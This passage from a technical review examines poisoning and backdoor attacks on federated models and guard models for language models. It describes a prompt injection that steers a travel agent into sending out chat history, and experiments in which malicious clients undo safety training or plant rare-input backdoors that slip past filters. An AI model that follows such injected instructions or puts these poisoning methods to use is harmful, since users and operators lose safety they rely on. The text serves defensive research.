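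Rose and colleagues set the threshold for an accusation so that about one innocent organisation in 1,000 would exceed it. The table shows the percentage of malicious organisations they identified in CIFAR-10 tests with ten organisations. Camel, an earlier method, approximately removes each organisation's data from the model and checks whether the mistake disappears.

| Attack | UTrace, one malicious | UTrace, four malicious | Camel, one malicious | Camel, four malicious |
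|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger with wrong labels | 99.8 | 95.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Same, with added label noise | 99.5 | 95.3 | 22.1 | 0 |
| Mislabelled group of similar images | 72.2 | 24.0 | 92.1 | 1.6 |
| Sleeper Agent (correct labels) | 35.3 | 0.2 | 79.4 | 9.4 |
| Witches' Brew (correct labels) | 50.0 | 0 | 25.0 | 0 |

UTrace works well against crude backdoors, but it often fails when attackers alter images only slightly and label them correctly, especially if several attackers split the poisoning among themselves. Tracing is also slow. Preparing the CIFAR-10 records took 374 hours, or 1,372 with protection against malicious servers. Each trace then took 44 to 217 seconds on a local network, but from 105 minutes to more than six hours over a simulated long-distance connection.

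UTrace doesn't transfer easily to phones, because a server that receives only sums has no gradients for individual clients. It may also miss clients that weaken a robust model by training on correctly labelled clean images. It relies on poisoned examples pushing the model towards the observed mistake, and such images may not stand out.

### Which checks protect a robust model

Norm limits work well against a single large update. In Lycklama and colleagues' experiments, one client could plant a backdoor in one round by enlarging its update 30 times on handwritten digits or 100 times on CIFAR-10. A suitable limit stopped this attack even when the attacker knew about the limit.

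Repeated attacks were harder to stop when they targeted rare inputs. With one malicious client in every round, a backdoor for common inputs, such as ordinary sevens, stayed below a 10% success rate. A backdoor for rare inputs, such as sevens written in the European style, reached 50% after 75 rounds on digits and 500 on CIFAR-10. Few honest clients have such images, so their updates do little to counteract the attack. Adding an artificial trigger to common images had a similar effect because it made them rare.

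An attack on robustness in general seems closer to the common case, because every honest client that trains adversarially counteracts it. A norm limit might therefore work when there are few attackers. But networks lose robustness quickly, and honest devices that train only on clean images push the model in the same direction as the attacker. Kim and colleagues didn't test their small repeated updates against a norm limit.

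The limit could also harm robustness. Zhu and colleagues found that stronger adversarial training moves clients' weights further from the average. If most devices train on clean images and the server bases its limit on the median update length, the limit may shrink the longer updates from the few devices that train adversarially.

Tests on the combined model avoid these problems because they measure robustness directly and need only the sum of the updates. After each round, the server can run PGD or the certification check on its own labelled data. These are the most important checks for a robust model. A norm limit also helps because it slows an attacker and gives the tests more time to detect a decline in robustness.

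If the model fails, however, the server can only discard the whole round, including the honest updates, and a malicious client can cause another failure the next time it takes part. A small consortium could identify the malicious member by checking who was present in the rounds that failed and absent from the rest. If ten of 20 members take part each round and one of them causes a failure every time it joins, an honest member has a 47% chance of fitting this pattern in one round. After ten rounds, the chance that any of the 19 honest members still fits is about 1%. This wouldn't work for phones that take part only once or twice, or for changes too small to make the model fail the test in a single round.

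### Adding noise to the sum

Differential privacy limits how much any client's data can affect the result. For example, the server can shrink any update longer than $M$ to length $M$ and add random noise to the sum. The strictest form of differential privacy, with privacy parameter $\epsilon$, guarantees that one client can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\epsilon}$, and $m$ clients by at most $e^{m\epsilon}$. With $\epsilon=1$, a backdoor that would otherwise appear in 1% of training runs could appear in at most 2.7% if one client is malicious. With ten malicious clients, the factor is about 22,000, which puts the bound above 100%, so it no longer limits how often the backdoor appears.

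Lycklama and colleagues expect noise to help against backdoors for rare inputs, because it makes memorising unusual examples harder, but they didn't test this. For the same reason, noise can lower accuracy for honest clients with unusual data.

Noise may be especially costly for adversarial training, which needs larger networks. If the server adds noise with standard deviation $\sigma M$ to each of $d$ weights in the sum of $K$ updates, the noise in the average has a length of about

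$$\frac{\sigma M\sqrt{d}}{K}$$

With $\sigma=1$, 1,000 clients and a million weights, the length of the noise equals $M$, the greatest length the average update could have without noise. Quadrupling the number of weights doubles the noise. Noise this large could lower both clean and adversarial accuracy, unless more clients take part in each round or they train only a small add-on. It also doesn't certify resistance to adversarial examples, since randomised smoothing gets its guarantee from noise added to the input.

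## Federated and on-device safeguards for language models

A language model takes its instructions as text, and it often reads other people's text in the same prompt, so an attacker can write instructions without computing any change to an input. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make the model break its safety rules. In a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into something the model will read on a user's behalf. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent (a language model that can use tools) planning a beach holiday. The agent opens a travel site where an attacker has hidden an instruction to send the user's chat history to another address.

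An attacker can send a language model any text, so no perturbation bound like 8/255 applies. Developers can fine-tune the model to refuse harmful requests (safety training). They can also add a guard model, a separate and much smaller classifier that screens the language model's inputs or outputs. A phone may be able to run a guard model even if the language model it protects is in the cloud.

### Guard models small enough for a device

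PromptGuard 2, the guard model in LlamaFirewall, has versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters. The table compares both with the first PromptGuard. The second column gives the share of English-language attacks each model catches at a threshold where 1% of harmless prompts cause a false alarm.

| Model | Attacks caught at 1% false alarms | AUC, English | AUC, multilingual | Time per check |
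|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 1 | 21.2% | 0.987 | 0.983 | 92.4 ms |
| PromptGuard 2, 86M | 97.5% | 0.98 | 0.995 | 92.4 ms |
| PromptGuard 2, 22M | 88.7% | 0.995 | 0.942 | 19.3 ms |

The first version had a slightly higher English AUC than the 86M model but caught only about a fifth of the attacks at the 1% threshold. AUC covers every threshold, including many that produce far too many false alarms to be usable, so it is a poor predictor of how a guard will perform in real use. As with the image detectors, most alarms are false when attacks are rare. If one prompt in 1,000 is an attack, about ten in eleven of the 86M model's alarms are false.

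Part of the improvement came from making the model's task easier. PromptGuard 1 was also meant to detect instructions that would divert an agent from its user's goal, but it couldn't do this reliably without information about that goal. PromptGuard 2 targets only explicit jailbreak techniques.

Chennabasappa and colleagues recommend the 22M model for devices with few resources. They measured processing times for texts of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) on an A100, a data-centre processor, so a phone would probably take longer.

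The guards were also tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 agent tasks with prompt injections. AlignmentCheck, another part of LlamaFirewall, uses a large language model to compare each of an agent's actions with the user's request.

| Guard | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2, 86M | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.8% | 42.7% |

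The small guard prevents more than half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, with almost no loss in the agent's performance. AlignmentCheck prevents more, but it raised too many false alarms to be practical when run with models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. AlignmentCheck, which takes the user's request into account, therefore has to run on a server for now. The small guard fits on a device but detects only known kinds of phrasing.

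These results come from recordings of ten language models facing one type of injection, so the attacks couldn't adapt to the guard. Anyone can download PromptGuard's weights, so attackers have the same white-box access that let them defeat the image detectors.

Meta uses LlamaFirewall in production. Its scanner for insecure code resolves about 90% of inputs with a first check that takes around 60 ms and passes the rest to a slower one that takes around 300 ms. A phone could divide the work similarly, with a small guard on the device and a larger one on a server for uncertain cases, but those texts would then leave the device.

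Newer guards run closer to the user. *GuardNet* (2026) describes a detector for injections and jailbreaks that runs inside a web application on an ordinary desktop processor, so the application doesn't need to call a separate guard service over the network.

*MobileGrail* (2026) covers agents that operate a phone by reading its screen. Its guard has to interpret screenshots, which takes a much larger model than PromptGuard. The table gives measurements on an Android device with a Snapdragon 8 Elite processor. The first two guards run on the device, and the time for the cloud model includes network delay.

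| Guard | Median time per check | Memory on the device |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B, 4-bit | 4.70 s | 3.67 GiB |
| LFM2.5-VL-1.6B | 5.64 s | 1.10 GiB |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (cloud) | 5.11 s | – |

Running the guard locally keeps everything on the screen private and takes about five seconds, similar to using the cloud, but that is a long wait if the guard checks every action. The guard writes out its reasoning before it decides, and training it to reason more briefly cut the average time by 19.4%. Its main detection score did not fall (72.8% compared with 71.0%), but its false-alarm rate rose to 14.3%. If that rate applied independently to each action, a ten-step task would trigger at least one false alarm about 79% of the time.

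### Training a guard model across clients

Real prompts would be good training data for a guard model, but they are often private. Jayathilaka (2025), in *Privacy-Preserving Prompt Injection Detection for LLMs Using Federated Learning*, tested whether clients could train a prompt injection detector without sharing their prompts.

The dataset had 509 prompts, which Jayathilaka labelled as harmless or malicious partly by hand and partly with simple rules. A ready-made language model turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Three clients trained a logistic regression, a simple classifier with one weight per number in the embedding plus a constant, on the embeddings of 407 prompts. After ten rounds of FedAvg, the federated detector classified all 102 test prompts correctly, and so did a detector trained in one place.

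Jayathilaka concludes that federated training can match central training even when the clients' data differ. The experiment is too small and too easy to support this. Only 51 of the test prompts were malicious, and a detector that misses 5.7% of attacks would still have a 5% chance of catching all 51. Neither the federated model nor the central one made a mistake, so the test can't show whether one is better. Measuring any loss of accuracy from federated training would require harder prompts, on which the central model sometimes fails.

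The clients' data may also have been less varied than described. According to the methods section, the second client had an even mix of prompts, but in the results section 90% of its prompts are malicious, like the third client's. Only the 90% figure would make the training set roughly balanced, as the balanced test set suggests it was. If that figure is correct, two of the three clients had nearly the same mix.

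Jayathilaka acknowledges that the dataset is small and presents the work as a proof of concept. Even with more data, labelling would remain a practical problem. Jayathilaka labelled the prompts before dividing them among the clients, but a phone that receives a prompt injection has no label for it. Users could report attacks they notice, though they would miss many, and a malicious user could submit false reports.

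A federated guard would also have to outperform a guard trained without private data, such as PromptGuard 2, which Chennabasappa and colleagues trained centrally on public and synthetic prompts. Jayathilaka's experiment doesn't show whether clients' own prompts would help a detector catch attacks that such a guard misses.

### Adversarial training on embeddings instead of words

PGD changes an input in many small steps, but words are discrete, so an attacker can't gradually change one into another. Searching through replacements is slow because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a 20-token prompt, there are about 640,000 ways to change one token and almost 200 billion ways to change two.

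Pang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *FedEAT*, avoid this search by changing the embeddings. In this case, the embeddings are the lists of numbers that a language model assigns to each token before processing it. If a token's embedding starts with 0.80 and 0.30, PGD can move these values to 0.78 and 0.33. No word may correspond to the result, so nobody could type the attack, but a model that resists it may also resist real changes in wording. If $z$ is the embedded prompt, $y$ the desired answer and $\lambda$ the weight given to robustness, the aim is

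$$\min_w\ L(w,z,y)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(w,z+\delta,y)$$

The paper's formula has a minus sign before $\lambda$, which would reward the model for failing under attack. This is probably a misprint, since the paper's algorithm trains the model to answer correctly on the altered embeddings.

The server combines the clients' weights $w_k$ with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them:

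$$w=\arg\min_{v}\sum_k\|w_k-v\|$$

A client that sends a very distant value pulls this point much less than it would pull an average. The server finds the point by repeatedly taking a weighted average that gives more weight to clients closer to the current estimate. Secure aggregation can compute such averages, so the server doesn't have to see individual updates.

Pang and colleagues tested the models on four classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, and attacked them by changing the wording of the examples. They report the attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified examples that the model gets wrong after the change. This rate can mislead when clean accuracy also changes, because it is calculated only over the examples that the model first classified correctly. The last two columns of the table therefore estimate adversarial accuracy,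 which is clean accuracy multiplied by the share of correct answers that stayed correct under attack, calculated for each task and then averaged. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Attack success: FedAvg | Attack success: FedEAT | Clean: FedAvg | Clean: FedEAT | Adversarial (estimate): FedAvg | Adversarial (estimate): FedEAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 25.9 | 25.2 | 77.2 | 75.5 | 56.9 | 55.9 |
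| Zephyr-7B | 17.6 | 14.4 | 72.9 | 70.6 | 59.8 | 60.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 15.0 | 16.6 | 62.5 | 70.1 | 51.4 | 56.4 |

Pang and colleagues highlight the lower attack success on Phi-3 and Zephyr, but clean accuracy also fell on both models, and the estimated share of correct answers under attack hardly changed. Mistral looks worse when judged by attack success, but its share of correct answers under attack rose an estimated five points, mostly because its clean accuracy rose. Gemma answered "yes" to every question in three of the four tasks, so its scores mean little.

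None of these tasks involves jailbreaks. FedEAT's technique comes from earlier work that trained a model centrally to refuse harmful requests, but Pang and colleagues trained on ordinary instructions and never measured refusals. They also reported no results with malicious clients, so it remains untested whether the geometric median protects the training.

### How malicious clients undo safety training

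Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025) explain in the survey *Federated Large Language Models* that few clients can train a language model from scratch, so most work on federated language models concerns fine-tuning. Clients usually train only low-rank (LoRA) weights. Jiang, Luo and colleagues also suggest that poisoning is harder with language models because text is discrete and the models are complex.

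An earlier experiment suggests that poisoning can be easy. Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, simulated ten clients fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 language model. Seven clients trained on ordinary conversations. The other three followed the same procedure, but their data paired harmful requests with answers that complied. The server picked three clients in each of 100 rounds.

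The table shows the percentage of the final model's answers to harmful requests that MD-Judge, a language model trained to assess safety, classified as safe. The honest clients' data came from LMSYS-Chat and WildChat, which are collections of real conversations. The malicious data came either from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, or from a language model.

| Method | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | LMSYS-Chat, generated | WildChat, BeaverTails | WildChat, generated |
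|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 66.2 | 66.2 | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| Attack, plain average | 26.0 | 11.4 | 12.3 | 5.8 |
| Attack, median | 23.9 | 13.7 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| Attack, trimmed mean | 26.4 | 9.6 | 14.0 | 6.0 |
| Attack, Krum | 27.9 | 16.7 | 9.4 | 7.9 |
| Attack, DnC | 25.4 | 12.1 | 7.1 | 9.0 |

The attacks barely changed helpfulness. On LMSYS-Chat, the score for ordinary requests was 4.19 without an attack and 4.14 or 4.19 with one. An operator who tests only ordinary performance would not notice the attack, as with image models that lose only their robustness.

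Ye and colleagues explain that the filters fail because malicious updates look like honest ones. Honest clients teach the model to answer ordinary questions directly and in detail, and malicious clients teach it to answer harmful questions the same way. When the researchers compared the directions of all the clients' updates, the malicious ones did not form a separate group, and in one round Krum gave two honest clients no weight.

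According to the abstract, the filters improved safety by at most 4%, but Krum gained 5.4 points in the second column. The test was also unusually hard for the filters. With three updates per round, Krum's guarantee holds only if none of the clients are malicious, but 71% of rounds would include at least one malicious client, and 18% would have a malicious majority. Results were similar in larger federations of 50 and 100 clients, with gains of at most six points.

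Later models were just as easy to poison. Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 in *Safe-FedLLM*. Two malicious clients out of ten lowered the share of safe answers from 75.8% to 20.8%.

### Safety tuning on the server

If the server can't identify the malicious updates, it can try to repair the combined model. Ye and colleagues had the server fine-tune the model after the last round on 1,000 examples, made up of harmful requests paired with safe answers and ordinary requests paired with helpful ones. They compared three sources for these examples. The table shows the percentage of safe answers, again according to MD-Judge.

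| Source of the examples | LMSYS-Chat, BeaverTails | LMSYS-Chat, generated | WildChat, BeaverTails | WildChat, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing datasets | 44.2 | 34.3 | 17.5 | 13.3 |
| Another language model | 84.2 | 83.1 | 82.1 | 72.5 |
| The poisoned model itself | 72.9 | 72.7 | 57.7 | 62.1 |

Examples from another language model worked best and made the final model safer than it had been without an attack. Helpfulness stayed about the same on LMSYS-Chat but fell from 4.40 to 4.13 on WildChat with generated malicious data. The poisoned model could also produce useful examples itself when the prompt included a reminder that the request was dangerous, but using these examples lowered helpfulness on LMSYS-Chat from 4.14 to 3.73 in one test and from 4.19 to 3.89 in the other.

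Some of the improvement comes from additional safety training rather than from repairing the attack's damage. Even without an attack, the honest clients' conversations left the model fairly unsafe, especially on WildChat, where tuning on the model's own examples raised the share of safe answers from 43.3% to 69.6%.

This approach works with secure aggregation because the server needs only the combined model. But the server must then train that model itself, which requires suitable examples and hardware. It trained for 500 steps, a sixth of the 3,000 that the clients ran in total over 100 rounds. If the clients continue training afterwards, malicious ones could weaken the model again, and the server would have to repeat the tuning before each release.

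The safety scores come from direct harmful requests, so they don't show whether the repaired model resists jailbreaks or whether the tuning would remove a backdoor that responds only to a trigger.

### Recognising harmful low-rank updates

Tao and colleagues disagree that harmful updates are indistinguishable from honest ones. Safe-FedLLM uses a probe, a small classifier trained in advance on labelled examples of both. For each update, it takes the changes to the LoRA weights in the model's first layer, scales them to a standard length and puts them in one long list $\tilde x$. The probability that the update is malicious is then

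$$s=\sigma(a^{\top}\tilde x+c)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $a$ and $c$ are what the probe learned.

This result may not really contradict that of Ye and colleagues. Krum and similar filters give every weight equal importance, so they miss a small but consistent difference among thousands of irrelevant ones. A classifier trained on labelled examples can learn which weights matter.

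Safe-FedLLM has three variants, each of which uses the probe's scores to set a client's influence on the average:

- Step-Level scores the update after each of the client's ten local training steps and keeps a running record of the results.
- Client-Level scores only the final update and averages over the rounds in which the client took part.
- Shadow-Level has each client train a second set of LoRA weights that never enters the shared model and serves only for detection. If the probe flags a share $\rho$ of the steps, the client's influence is multiplied by $(1-\rho)^7$.

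Under Shadow-Level, a client with two of ten steps flagged keeps 21% of its influence, and one with five flagged keeps less than 1%. If the average influence in a round drops below 0.2, the server skips the round.

The table shows the percentage of answers that were safe when three of the ten clients were malicious and the malicious data came from BeaverTails. Qwen refers to Qwen2.5, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

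| Method | Llama 3.1, LMSYS-Chat | Llama 3.1, WildChat | Qwen, LMSYS-Chat | Qwen, WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 75.8 | 53.9 | 96.2 | 95.0 |
| Plain average | 14.8 | 7.9 | 44.2 | 37.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 20.6 | 4.4 | 59.0 | 61.0 |
| DnC | 16.9 | 6.4 | 67.1 | 64.6 |
| Step-Level | 76.4 | 52.5 | 58.5 | 72.1 |
| Client-Level | 66.0 | 54.8 | 56.7 | 75.8 |
| Shadow-Level | 77.1 | 51.4 | 96.9 | 96.0 |

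Shadow-Level restored almost all of the lost safety on both models. On Llama, it flagged more than 99% of malicious updates and fewer than 1% of honest ones. The other two variants wrongly flagged 2.5% to 18.3% of honest updates, and both did worse than DnC on Qwen with LMSYS-Chat. Ordinary filters failed in the Llama tests, but two of them, DnC and Multi-Krum, helped considerably on Qwen.

Tao and colleagues call the method lightweight, and training time rose by only 3%, from 2 hours 35 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes. But Shadow-Level, the best-performing variant, doubled graphics memory use from 20.6 to 41.2 GB. That increase would matter to most institutions, and no phone could provide either amount.

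The tests also favoured the probe. It learned from different examples in the same datasets that the malicious clients later used, and every client started from the same LoRA weights as in the probe's training. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that real federations may not be able to guarantee the same starting weights and that a probe for one language model may not work on another. They don't report testing the probe on a kind of malicious data it had never seen, or against an attacker who knows about it.

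Shadow-Level also relies on the clients to cooperate. It judges each client by a second set of weights that the client trains itself, and nothing forces the client to use the same data for both sets. The other variants examine the weights that enter the average, but the probe becomes less accurate as the shared model changes. They therefore stop updating a client's score after round 20 and miss any later change in its behaviour. In a federation of 10,000 phones with 100 per round, at least 80% of clients would have no score by round 20.

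Like most filters, Safe-FedLLM needs to see individual updates, which ordinary secure aggregation hides. Step-Level even needs the intermediate ones.

### Poisoning a federated guard model

Ye et al. and Tao et al. poisoned the language model itself, and neither tested an attack on a guard model that clients train together. Jayathilaka leaves poisoning to future work. A single malicious client in Jayathilaka's experiment would have had a third of the influence, because the experiment used a plain average over three clients.

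As with the poisoned intrusion detectors, a malicious client might want the guard to accept one kind of attack but still catch the rest. Another might want to cause so many false alarms that users switch the guard off.

A small guard is easier to protect than a large language model in one respect, because a client can prove more quickly that its update is within a norm limit. Bell and colleagues measured a proof time of 0.29 milliseconds per weight on a laptop. At that rate, the proof would take about a tenth of a second for a classifier with a few hundred weights, and almost two hours for all 22 million weights of the smaller PromptGuard 2. A norm limit doesn't stop slow, repeated attacks, so the server would also need to test the guard after every round on its own labelled prompts, sorted by type of attack.
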